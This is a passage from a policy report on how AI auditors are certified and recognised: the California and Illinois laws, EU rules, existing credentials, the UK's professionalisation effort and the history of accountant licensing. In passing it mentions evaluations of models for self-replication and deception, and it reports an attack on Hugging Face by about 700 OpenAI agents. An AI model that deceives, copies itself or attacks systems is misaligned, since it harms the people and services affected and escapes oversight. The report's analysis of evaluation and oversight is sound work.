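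A less prominent clause of AB 1405 may matter more to certifiers. It requires registered auditors to comply with any "additional professional standards" on independence, integrity, competence or conduct that the agency adopts. The agency also has a general power to make the regulations it reasonably needs. It could perhaps use these powers to require a certificate, or to accept one as proof that a team is competent. It is debatable whether a rule requiring a private body's exam would count as a "professional standard", but no other provision of the Act gives the agency a clearer way to give certificates more regulatory recognition.

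California also sets penalties for auditors, which Illinois does not. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. A violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the attorney general, after written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. An auditor removed from the register could no longer lawfully do covered audits in the state.

In 2025 the agency told the Committee on Appropriations that it estimated the scheme would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year to run under the earlier version of the bill. The final law caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of administration. If 100 auditors registered (the number is a guess) and their fees covered a $5 million budget, each would pay $50,000 a year. The state could charge less and make up the difference, but a fee that large would keep out individuals and small firms, however skilled,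 and leave those who paid it with less to spend on a voluntary certificate.

### The accountants' exemption

Accountants got much better terms. They must register like everyone else, but someone with a current licence from the California Board of Accountancy, or a firm with the board's permit, counts as meeting the new rules on what an audit report must contain and all the standards on independence, objectivity and competence. In return, they must comply with the state's accountancy law and with the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a private professional body. Attestation is an accountant's formal report on someone else's claim.

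The legislature's digest of the law describes the exemption as relief from certain requirements on reporting information to the agency, but in the operative clauses it applies to the report that goes to the audited company. Accountants must still fill in the registration form and list their certificates.

This is deemed status of the kind described earlier, given to an accounting licence. It does not mean that any accountant may lawfully audit a frontier model, since the AICPA's code requires professional competence and due care, and an accountant who takes on work beyond her ability breaches it. But the Board of Accountancy decides such cases. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has violated the Act, it notifies the board, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. The board's staff know how to judge an audit of accounts but may know little about whether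 somebody tested a language model properly.

The exemption also limits what a new certificate could gain in California. Accountants are deemed to satisfy even the "additional professional standards" that the agency may adopt. If the agency used that clause to require an AI audit certificate, the requirement would bind safety laboratories and specialist consultancies but apparently not the licensed accounting firms that compete with them. The certifier would then have official backing only among the auditors who probably know the most about AI, while accountants could rely on the credential they already have, which clients trust.

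It is less clear how the accountants obtained the exemption. In August 2025, the Committee on Appropriations reported the Board of Accountancy's worries that the bill would create inconsistencies in who performed audits and how, overlapping regulatory responsibilities, and extra costs. The bill had no special treatment for accountants at that stage. The final version removes much of the overlap by leaving accountants to the board. Accountants, who have been licensed by states for more than a century, had a public body to speak for their system of oversight, while holders of AI audit certificates had nothing comparable.

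### Was the register premature?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as part of an industry coalition. *AB 1405* (2025), by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, gives the fullest account of the coalition's case. The coalition called the bill premature because it would require third-party audits before comprehensive standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight existed. It argued that companies would face costly, inconsistent audits, and that bad audits would damage trust in both AI and auditing. It also objected that the bill lacked meaningful professional requirements for auditors. It wanted the state to encourage voluntary third-party assessments and self-assessments first.

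At the hearing, the Chamber's witness raised a narrower version of the objection, warning that a registry without clear standards would promote questionable audits and "breed distrust". The bill's sponsor replied that the bill mandated no audits and only made auditors accountable. Both statements come from Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a summary written by software and so only a rough guide to what people said.

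The sponsor was right about the mandate. The 2025 text applied only to audits that another state statute required, and the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that no statute then required any. Supporters also argued that the field's immaturity was a reason for the measure. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, told the committee that a new field needs structure and standards to grow. Oakland Privacy, another advocacy group, expected businesses to need auditors soon under proposed rules and thought a list of auditors would help, especially for companies that had never bought an audit.

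The Chamber wanted good auditors before public rules, while supporters wanted public rules so that good auditors would appear. Both could be right, because auditors and clients are each waiting for the other. The Chamber's point about dates is weaker now. The legislature moved the start from January 2027 to January 2029, and Illinois has meanwhile made some audits compulsory, so clients will need auditors whether or not the field is ready.

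The complaint about quality has held up better. The law requires the agency to state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, and requires auditors to display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits. Clients will often see the number but may never see the disclaimer. If they take the number as a sign of approval, they may trust a weak auditor whose quality nobody has tested. A certificate that distinguished good auditors from bad ones would reduce that danger, but only if clients could identify such certificates, and the register isn't designed to help them do so.

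### California's independent verification organisations

SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, the same day as AB 1405, comes closer to judging competence. The final text defines an independent verification organisation (IVO) as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics and methods to use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In its analysis of an earlier version, also titled *SB 813*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called IVOs "effectively super-auditors", able to assess whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance.

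By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish the requirements for applicants and the criteria for choosing among them. Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may take payment from those companies at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings.

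The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include misleading statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, failure to follow appropriate standards, and cybersecurity lapses. Each year, an IVO reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding. If officials use these powers, they will collect information about auditors that a private client can't easily get.

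The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, objected that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications. The bill did not require a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation under a recognised framework or independent validation of an applicant's methods. The group wrote its letter on 25 August, the day after major amendments, and the final law has none of these requirements either. The Alliance's members include Microsoft and OpenAI, which could face such audits, and EY, which could sell them, but its description of the text is accurate. It also observed correctly that a state designation can give auditors credibility with customers and courts whether or not they deserve it.

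The Alliance concluded that California should build on national and international accreditation, which would give the existing chain of certifiers and accreditors the recognition it lacks. The law allows this. In writing its criteria, the agency must identify and consider existing standards from government, standards bodies, auditing organisations and auditors themselves, though it need not adopt any of them. Where practicable, it must also align its criteria with existing professional and regulatory standards and let people reuse reports and assessments they prepared for substantially similar requirements. An auditing firm that has already passed an accreditor's assessment might submit the result instead of fresh evidence of its impartiality and staffing.

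An IVO may gain little from the title. The law does not require companies to hire one or undergo an audit. The main legal benefit arises in lawsuits over harm caused by AI, where the fact that someone performed an audit in accordance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer could point to the audit as a sign of care, but the court could still find against the developer.

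That benefit depends on the standard used, and the clause does not mention who performed the audit. On a plain reading, a developer gets the same help in court from any auditor who follows an identified standard as from an IVO. A certificate showing that an auditor can apply such a standard might then be worth almost as much as designation. The law is vague about how the agency will identify standards, as the Business Software Alliance complained. The Alliance also feared that companies would feel pressure to buy audits defensively. If they do, the clause will create some demand for audits even though the legislature chose not to require them.

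Earlier drafts offered stronger recognition, as the digests preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. At first the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and the developer of a certified model would have been presumed in a lawsuit to have taken reasonable care. A later draft dropped that presumption and gave the work to a new state commission. A further version would have had the commission develop standards for auditors itself. In August 2026 the legislature removed the commission and gave a smaller task to an existing agency. Each change reduced what the state promised companies that hired a designated body, and so gave auditors less reason to seek designation.

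### How the dates fit together

The Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for writing its criteria for IVOs. California need not have designated anyone by then, and its register may open up to a year later. Unless the California agency works ahead of schedule, developers will choose their first auditors under the Illinois law without a list of designated experts or a register to consult. Morrison Foerster already advises developers to identify potential auditors before 2028.

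Developers' early choices of auditor may count for more than any certificate. An auditor who works for a large developer in 2028 will soon have a published, redacted report and a well-known client. When she applies in California or bids for the next Illinois audit, she can show the experience mentioned in the Illinois test. A newcomer with an excellent exam result but no clients will find that hard to match. Certifiers would have a better chance if they established their certificates during 2027, while developers are still looking for auditors and no auditor has a record under the new law.

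The two states' rules may also overlap from 2029. An auditor who checks a developer's frontier framework for Illinois will often examine controls that California's SB 53 also requires, and if she does the work in California, it might count as a covered audit there. AB 1405 protects audits required by other statutes that were in operation before its own effective dates, but it is unclear whether an Illinois statute qualifies, so cautious auditors will probably register in California.

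Registration could cause problems at first because the agency begins issuing registration numbers on 1 January 2029, the same day the ban on unregistered audits takes effect. Any delay in registration would leave auditors unable to work lawfully. The Illinois agency's first report to its legislature is also due that day and must include any changes to the law that the agency recommends. By then, its officials may have read a year's worth of audit reports and be able to say whether "demonstrated competence" was enough.

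### New York City and Europe

New York City defined an AI auditor earlier, in its rules for Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. Under the law, employers may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The rules exclude auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and those with a job or a financial interest at the employer or vendor, but they set no test of skill. They specify the audit's central calculation, which compares how often the tool selects or favours candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The lack of a competence test probably does less harm there than it would in Illinois, because an auditor who follows a prescribed formula has less room for error than one who must decide whether a laboratory's safety controls work.

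Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act sets stricter conditions for auditors than Illinois does. Very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The auditing organisation needs proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and proven objectivity and professional ethics. Adherence to codes of practice or appropriate standards counts as evidence of objectivity and ethics. The auditor must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. As in Illinois, the platform picks the auditor, and no exam or certificate is enough to qualify one.

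The EU's AI Act uses a different model for high-risk AI systems. A notified body, designated by a national authority, assesses whether a system conforms to the law. A body applying for designation must submit either an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, documents that prove it meets the requirements. Accreditation is thus a recognized but optional way to qualify, which is much closer to what a private auditing firm would want from California. The Act requires notified bodies to have competent staff but names no certificate for individuals. The model's reach is also limited, because providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

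Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit, with exceptions, to having adequately qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. Signatories choose the evaluators themselves, looking for expertise in the relevant risk and skill in testing models. One exception covers a developer that searched early and could not find anyone suitable. Although the Code does not give any certificate this role, a trusted one could make that exception harder to use, since a developer would have trouble claiming that it found nobody when certified evaluators were available.

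### What officials could still decide

Statutory text shows who may give weight to a certificate, but not whether they will. Two regulators applying the same text could produce very different markets if one asked every applicant which body examined its staff and how, while the other accepted whatever the applicant entered on the form.

In California, the Government Operations Agency has most of the discretion. It will design the registration form, decide which certificates are "relevant", choose any additional standards for auditors and write the criteria for IVOs. It could require registrants to name the issuer of each certificate, which would restore a requirement the legislature dropped and take little effort. It could also treat accreditation as partial proof that a firm deserves designation. That would raise accreditation of auditing firms to "some evidence" on the scale but leave the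 rating of personal certificates unchanged.

The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must consult auditors and standards bodies as appropriate. Certifiers can therefore argue for recognition, but companies that expect to be audited can also take part, and they may prefer looser criteria. If no accredited certificate for individual AI auditors exists when the agency writes the criteria, it may rely on experience and on accountants' standards because those are available.

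In Illinois, the meaning of "demonstrated competence" may stay unclear for longer. The attorney general has no duty to explain the phrase in advance and may never bring a case about it. Developers' lawyers will have to guess what it means, and a cautious lawyer might ask auditors for certificates, which the law doesn't mention, just to have something on file.

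## The credentials AI auditors can hold today, and what practitioners say of them

An AI auditor in 2026 could hold several kinds of certificates. ISACA, an international association for IT auditors, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) each set an exam. ForHumanity, a non-profit, and BABL AI, an auditing firm, run their own training and certify people who complete it. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) offers training and a code of conduct. Training companies also teach people to lead audits against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

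| Credential | What it covers | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA, Advanced in AI Audit | AI governance and risk, AI operations, audit tools and techniques | Holders of ISACA's older audit certificate or another accepted audit or accounting qualification |
| IAPP, AI Governance Professional | Laws and frameworks on AI, and how an organisation should govern its development and use | Anyone who passes the exam |
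| ForHumanity certified auditor | ForHumanity's own audit criteria, one scheme at a time | People who pass its courses |
| BABL AI auditor certificate | Risk assessment, bias testing, governance and audit method | People who complete its courses |
| IAAA training | Algorithm auditing and professional conduct | People who take its courses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | Planning and leading an audit of an AI management system | Anyone for the course, though the full title usually takes audit experience |

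ISACA launched its certificate in 2025 for people who have already proved their knowledge of auditing elsewhere, so most of the exam's 90 multiple-choice questions are about AI. The IAPP's exam dates from 2024, has no entry requirement and is not mainly about auditing. Groves and colleagues cite it as a certificate designed for people who manage AI inside a company. An outside auditor needs to know much of the same law but must also gather evidence from a client that may not want to provide it.

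Each of these two exams cost several hundred dollars in 2025, so the fee alone is unlikely to put off a working auditor. The $6,000 in the earlier example was far higher, but it included lost working time.

ForHumanity writes audit criteria, teaches them and certifies the people it has taught. BABL AI trains and certifies auditors and also sells audits, including of hiring tools. Combining these roles is common in a new profession because few others could write the course. But each organisation benefits if its own method succeeds, and BABL AI competes for work with some of the people it might certify. A small organisation may also find it hard to keep certification decisions separate from training and examining, as ISO/IEC 17024 requires.

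ISACA and the IAPP have a longer record as certifiers. The American accreditor ANAB has accredited ISACA's main audit certificate and the IAPP's main privacy certificates. That accreditation doesn't automatically cover their newer AI certificates, but it shows that both bodies can run an exam that satisfies an accreditor. A certifier accredited only by ANAB would still count as unaccredited in the British finding that no issuer of AI assurance certificates had accreditation from UKAS, even though ANAB and UKAS belong to the same system of mutual recognition.

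These certificates have little official recognition. California will publish whatever certificates a registered auditor lists, and the UK government mentioned the IAPP's certificate in its roadmap as one that may teach some of the skills an AI auditor needs. Both fall far short of a regulator allowing people to perform a task because they hold a certificate.

### Dangerous capabilities are missing from the exams

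None of these credentials appears to test whether its holder can find a dangerous capability in a frontier model, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The exams and courses focus on governance, law, bias and audit method. Groves and colleagues suggest that universities could offer modules on evaluating AI systems for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which implies that they also saw a gap in the training.

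A multiple-choice exam would be a poor test of this work. A model may show an ability under one prompt but not another, so an evaluator has to be good at eliciting its best performance. A fair exam might give candidates a model with a hidden ability known to the examiner and test whether they can find it. That would cost far more to build and mark than 90 questions, and the examiner would need new models regularly because candidates would soon share the answers.

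The content would also age quickly. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that methods for evaluating autonomous systems, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If this one person's estimate is even roughly right, an exam written for chatbots would have missed most of what an evaluator of agents has to know. The same practitioner wanted a certificate general enough to survive changes in the field and precise enough to mean something, but existing issuers have mostly chosen to be general.

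Leading evaluators of frontier models seem to get work through reputation. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. While there, the team tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in March 2023, looking for signs that it could acquire resources and copy itself. Apollo Research, a British organisation, tested OpenAI's o1 model for deceptive behaviour in 2024. OpenAI described the tests when it released the models but did not cite any personal certificates held by the testers. The IAPP and ISACA certificates in AI did not exist when METR's team tested GPT-4, so they could not have been a reason for choosing the team.

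Developers rarely explain in public why they choose one evaluator over another, so the role of reputation has to be inferred. The inference is fairly safe because both organisations publish their methods and results, which a developer's own researchers can read and judge. A certificate therefore adds little for developers. A state official who has to decide whether METR or an unknown competitor is competent is in a weaker position to judge, as is a member of the public reading a redacted report.

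### How ISO/IEC 42001 spread without a mandate

Certificates for companies have done better than certificates for people. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that several of its AI services had been certified, and Anthropic announced its own certification in January 2025. Microsoft and Google have also obtained certificates for some of their AI products, and no law required any of the four companies to do so.

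To get certified, a company first decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. It then sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities to named people, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their likely effects on people and society, and runs internal audits to check whether staff follow the procedures. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, and the company must state which apply and justify leaving out the rest. An outside certifier audits all this in the two stages described earlier.

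ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for those certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and adds AI-specific requirements, including for staff competence. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were certified before the final version came out, so large companies evidently valued the certificate even when the international rules for issuing it were incomplete.

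This shows that buyers and sellers can escape the waiting game without public backing, but ISO/IEC 42001 had several advantages that a new exam for AI auditors lacks. Cloud companies sell to thousands of businesses. Many of these businesses already asked suppliers for information security certificates, so their purchasing staff only had to add a line to a form. The cost is small for a cloud company with billions in revenue, and it can use a single certificate to answer the same question from many customers. These customers are the repeat buyers who, according to the theory, could sustain a private certificate.

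One interviewee from a multinational consulting firm gave Groves and colleagues an example of how such demand spreads. The firm, a large private buyer, asked a smaller company it worked with to go through a certification process, giving a first push that might otherwise have come from a legislature. The smaller company found the process very intensive, but afterwards it could also do business with many of the firm's competitors.

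Regulation may still have played a part, even without a mandate. The EU was adopting its AI Act when the standard appeared, and a developer might reasonably have expected orderly records of risk assessments to be useful under it. The fact that companies sought certificates doesn't show how many would have done so if they had expected no AI law.

Several of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed were sceptical of the certificate's worth as evidence of safety. They complained that, under the standard, auditors often check whether a process exists but not how well the company carries it out. For example, if developers must assess how their models could affect the public, one company might spend two months on the assessment, consult outside experts and delay a release because of what they find, while another might fill in four pages on the afternoon before the audit. An interviewee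 who works in AI auditing said companies could meet some of the criteria by doing either very little or an enormous amount.

That criticism applies partly to auditors. A good auditor would ask why the four-page assessment was so short and might refuse to accept it. But the practitioners also found the standard vague enough that two auditors in the same industry could interpret it differently. This leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement, which makes competence more important but also harder to test, since examiners can't easily mark an answer wrong when the standard allows several.

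The public may think such certificates cover more than they do. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. These people are unlikely to distinguish a certified management system from a certified model.

The spread of ISO/IEC 42001 has created some demand for certified individuals, since certifiers need people to carry out the audits. A lead auditor course commonly takes about five days and ends in an exam. PECB, one of the larger issuers, gives people who pass without work experience the title of provisional auditor and reserves "lead auditor" for those with years of experience and several hundred hours of audits. Certifiers hire auditors repeatedly, so a personal certificate should be useful to them, but they must still check that their auditors are competent, and a lead auditor certificate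 is only part of the evidence.

### What practitioners want from a certificate

Calls to vet AI auditors are older than most of these certificates. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to algorithmic audits. They also surveyed 152 people and interviewed 10 industry leaders. Their recommendations included compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards, publication of the main findings, and formal evaluation and "potentially" accreditation of auditors. In 2022 the field had neither a legal duty to be audited nor a standard to audit against, apart from New York City's law on hiring tools, which the city did not yet enforce.

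Groves and colleagues looked more closely at certification. They worked for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy organisation. Between November 2024 and February 2025 they held 15 semi-structured interviews with participants including auditors, model evaluators, people from standards bodies, and organisations that sell training or certification. The interviews covered what AI assurance is for, what it needs to work well, and what role a professional industry could play.

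Nearly all of the practitioners thought some form of accreditation or certification would help. Their usual reason was that a certificate would help an auditor persuade clients that her services were worth buying. A model evaluator suggested that companies might feel safer adopting AI if they could choose evaluators from a certified pool. Others hoped that certification would clarify who is responsible for what in an audit.

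Interviewees disagreed, however, about who should do the certifying. Many suggested that their own organisation was best placed, but this is a weak basis for choosing a certifier, because people who have spent years building a training programme probably think it is good. There was more agreement that governments or national accreditation schemes should support whatever certification emerged. One interviewee wanted UKAS to oversee it in Britain, and two suggested that regulators could act against certificate holders who broke professional norms.

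Most interviewees therefore wanted some form of public recognition, though they disagreed about how much it should do. One who works on certifying auditors thought the most direct way to build the profession was to require annual audits and give people a couple of years to prepare. Others doubted that governments would do much, because politicians in Britain and the United States were turning against new regulation at the time of the interviews. Illinois has since adopted a similar audit requirement for a handful of developers, but it doesn't require the auditors to be certified.

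Mandatory audits would not necessarily favour certificate holders. One interviewee had feared that only the largest firms could meet the audit rules in the EU's Digital Services Act, and thought the Big Four accounting firms had taken most of that market. If this is right, platforms that needed a credible auditor quickly chose well-known firms with enough staff. A new certificate would have to compete with those firms' reputations.

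Some interviewees also questioned what a certificate would prove. One said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell which are which. Another said that many people already doing the work have plenty of expertise and don't need another certificate.

Groves and colleagues inferred from remarks like these that if experienced auditors don't bother to get certified, most holders will be newcomers, and clients may come to see a certificate as a sign of little practical experience. No interviewee reported that this had happened. Such a certificate would be the reverse of Spence's signal. An expert may find the exam easy but still have less to gain from it than a newcomer, because her clients already know her work.

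The danger would be smaller if METR's evaluators and senior auditors at large firms took the exam first, because the certificate would gain some of their reputation. One interviewee proposed a separate level for experienced people, which might also help because senior auditors would no longer share a title with people who had just finished the course. ISACA's entry requirement has a similar effect because it excludes people with no audit qualification, but that also rules out a machine-learning researcher who has tested models for five years and doesn't have one.

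Individual certificates have another limitation. The interviewees thought one person was unlikely to have all the necessary technical, legal and risk-management skills in depth, and preferred teams of specialists who could explain their findings to each other. If they are right, a general certificate proves only some familiarity with each field. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks, for example in technical testing or legal analysis. A client would then have to check that the team's certificates covered the whole job, and individual exams would not show whether the lawyer and data scientist could work together.

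### How far to trust the practitioners

Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial and reflects the interviewees' own incentives. At least three of the 12 participants they name came from organisations that issue AI credentials (ForHumanity, BABL AI and the IAPP), so these participants' support for certification is unsurprising. Doubts from people who sell audits or certificates are more informative, because they have less to gain by expressing them.

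The study also included few people who work on frontier safety. It lists only two of its 15 participants as working on model evaluations, though two others gave no specialism. METR's head of policy took part, but nothing indicates whether METR would want its staff certified. The study interviewed more suppliers than buyers. Buyers' views matter most for whether a certificate will spread, and they remain largely unknown.

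A larger survey has a similar problem. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, is a British professional body that awards qualifications and chartered status. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that its deputy president, Emma Logan, said in September 2026 that four in five members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. The figure combines training with certification, so it includes members who want only a course. It also covers ethics in AI work generally. People who join a professional body probably value credentials more than those who don't.

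Evidence from employers is scarcer but more useful. The UK government reported that assurance firms, especially small ones, struggle to find people with the right skills, and that the lack of relevant qualifications makes hiring harder. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that firms trained AI auditors themselves because existing courses were expensive and of little practical use. In *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from ICAEW, the institute for chartered accountants in England and Wales, one practitioner said her learning was entirely self-driven because no university course existed.

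These firms seem to want a certificate for junior staff, provided the course behind it teaches something useful. That fits the theory's prediction that personal certificates should matter in hiring before they matter in audit contracts. It doesn't prove the prediction, since an employer can complain about a shortage of qualified applicants and still ignore the certificates applicants have.

Reports of demand from clients also conflict. Groves and colleagues cite earlier findings by British regulators that demand for third-party AI assurance lagged behind supply. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes stronger demand, with investors asking for evidence of assurance, insurers taking it into account and procurement teams beginning to write AI governance into contracts. techUK is a trade association whose members sell AI and assurance services, and it gives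 no figures for these trends. Demand may well have grown between the two accounts, but clients who want audits do not necessarily want certified auditors.

### Britain tries to build a profession

The UK government has done more than most to plan for a recognised certificate. Its September 2025 roadmap compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certify or register individuals, certify the methods they use, or accredit the firms they work for. The plan excluded certificates for AI products. The government chose to start with individuals, largely because it thought the other routes were less developed.

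If audit methods were certified, clients could expect every firm with a given certificate to follow the same procedure. But auditors often combine several methods to suit a client, and certifying each one would take time and money. The government cited the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and was expensive enough that many firms opted out. A certificate might also imply that experts agreed on a method when they didn't, and discourage firms from improving an approved method.

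An advantage of accrediting firms was that UKAS already ran a system for it, with links to accreditors abroad. But UKAS had few standards to apply, and its pilot for certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001 covered only one kind of audit.

The government expected certificates for individuals to help firms show that they employed skilled people, and to reassure newcomers that a qualification was worth the effort. It thought auditing was a sensible place to start because auditing was more mature than other kinds of AI assurance. The UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards in a related field, offered a model.

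Disagreement among experts about how to test a model weakens the case for certifying individuals first, because examiners have as much trouble writing a question about a disputed method as certifiers have approving it. The government partly accepted this, since it wanted a skills framework before any certificate. Individuals may still be the easiest place to begin, because a framework can describe general abilities, such as statistics or knowledge of the law, while methods remain in dispute. A certificate based on those abilities would be useful in hiring but would be weaker evidence that the holder could audit a frontier developer.

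The roadmap's evidence of demand was also thin. The government wrote that demand for a profession was increasing, and cited a call from BCS to register AI assurance professionals and certificates from the Alliance for Data Science Professionals. Both examples come from bodies that would supply registration or certificates, and neither shows that clients want to hire registered auditors.

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, for an initial year. BCS announced that the other founding organisations were UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, along with two independent experts. Including UKAS from the start could prevent a common problem, in which a new certifier designs an exam and only later learns that it doesn't meet the accreditor's requirements.

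Several members also have something to gain. BCS has recommended that the government require AI practitioners to be professionally registered, ideally with chartered status, which BCS awards. The British Standards Institution sells AI certification and testing. One of the independent experts, Adam Leon Smith, took part in the interviews by Groves and colleagues, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published. Much of the British evidence for a profession thus comes from people who are now helping to build it. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, though they may be right and few others know the subject as well.

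The consortium's three main tasks for its first year are a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills and competencies, and a map of the information auditors need from clients. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, it will also make recommendations on data standards, compatibility with other countries' rules, and how the profession should grow, including the still-open choice between certification and registration. BCS expects that members of the profession will probably use a register to show that they follow the code.

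A register like this could open before anyone has agreed on a test of competence. Auditors would join by promising to act independently and honestly, and might lose their place if they didn't. That would help, since a competent auditor can still be dishonest. But clients could easily mistake a government-backed register of AI assurance professionals for a list of competent auditors. California's register carries a similar risk, though the law there at least requires a disclaimer.

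So far the consortium has produced more plans than results. techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 28 September 2026, described the code, the framework and the map as still under way, and listed the lack of an agreed competency framework among the sector's problems. Participants at the meeting were due to test the emerging framework against practitioners' experience and discuss a path to certification. A year after the roadmap, a British AI auditor had no new certificate to apply for, though after less than four months this is no sign that the consortium has failed.

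When Logan argued for urgency that month, she cited the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by about 700 OpenAI agents. Foreseeing that agents might behave this way takes skill in testing autonomous systems, which the existing certificates hardly cover. None of the consortium's founding organisations specialises in evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities, though the consortium also has observers and an industry advisory group. Unless the skills framework gives such evaluations their own track, a British certificate could win official recognition and still be of little use in choosing who should test the most dangerous systems.

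Auditors hoping to use a British certificate abroad may have little time to earn one. The consortium's first year ends in June 2027, and an exam can follow only after the framework is finished. Illinois requires its first audits from January 2028. That leaves about six months for the exam to become available and for an auditor bidding for that work to pass it and persuade an American developer that the certificate had value.

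## How private credentials for individuals won recognition in other professions

American accountants, crane operators and cybersecurity workers all started with private societies or exams. Public authorities took from four years to more than a decade to recognize them. Officials usually absorbed a private credential into a public title or added a second check by someone who could see the holder's work, rather than accepting the credential as it stood.

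### Accountants

New York's accountants organised themselves first. The Institute of Accounts, founded in 1882, examined candidates for its senior grade, and the American Association of Public Accountants was founded in 1887. The association's influence was limited because the profession had no statutory basis, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Clients chose accountants mainly by reputation, and British investors often sent chartered accountants from home to check the American companies they had invested in.

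The accountants themselves asked for the first law, and no single scandal led to it. In 1892 the association applied to the Regents, who supervise education in New York, for a college of accounts that could grant degrees. The Regents allowed only a trial school, which soon closed. A bill failed in 1895, but the legislature passed one in 1896 after the two societies joined forces.

The 1896 law created the title of certified public accountant (CPA) and made it an offence to use the title without a certificate from the Regents, but anyone could still work as an accountant. Candidates had to pass an exam, although the Regents could excuse people already in practice. Membership of a private society gained no legal weight, though the state's first examiners included leading members of the societies.

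Other states copied the law, and by 1925 every American jurisdiction was giving CPA exams, according to Haberman's *National Association of State Boards of Accountancy*. The District of Columbia still had no CPA law in 1921, when the new National Association of Certified Public Accountants incorporated there and began selling "CPA" certificates to people who had passed no state exam. The association looked respectable, and its *C. P. A. Bulletin, No. 2, December 1, 1921* (1921) resembled the official newsletter of any professional society. Congress gave the District a CPA law in 1923, and a federal appeals court ruled the same year that the association had no power to confer the CPA title.

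Nobody could bring a similar case over the title "certified AI auditor" today, because no law reserves it. Someone who sold such certificates by post might break consumer protection law by lying about them, but could otherwise keep selling them.

The genuine certificates also varied, since each state set its own exam. In 1917 the successor to the 1887 association began offering an exam that state boards could adopt, and by 1952 all of them had. The same body, now called the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, still writes and marks the exam, while 54 boards issue the licences. The private exam took 35 years to become exclusive, the top step on the scale of recognition, and it did so only as one part of a public licence.

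The 1896 law provided for certifying accountants but did not require anyone to hire them. The Securities Act of 1933 then required companies selling securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent "public or certified" accountant. The number of CPAs has grown from about 15,000 that year to well over half a million now, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*. The Act does not explain the whole increase, because the economy and the tax code also grew, and the Act allowed accountants who were not CPAs to certify accounts. But states had been testing accountants for 37 years before the federal government created much of the demand for them. AI auditing in Illinois is developing in the reverse order, with audits becoming compulsory before there is any test for auditors.

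Exams and licences did not prevent the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. Arthur Andersen, a firm of CPAs, audited both Enron and WorldCom. The profession also had firms review one another, and Deloitte & Touche's review of Andersen, published weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, was favourable. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Firms auditing public companies had to register with the board, which would inspect their audits every year if they had more than 100 such clients and at least every three years otherwise.

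The PCAOB left individual certificates to the states and concentrated on firms and their work. A public body began inspecting accountants' audits of public companies 106 years after the United States began examining accountants. The accountants' exemption in California's AB 1405 relies on the older parts of this system, the licence and the code of conduct, because the PCAOB's inspections do not cover AI audits.

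### Crane operators

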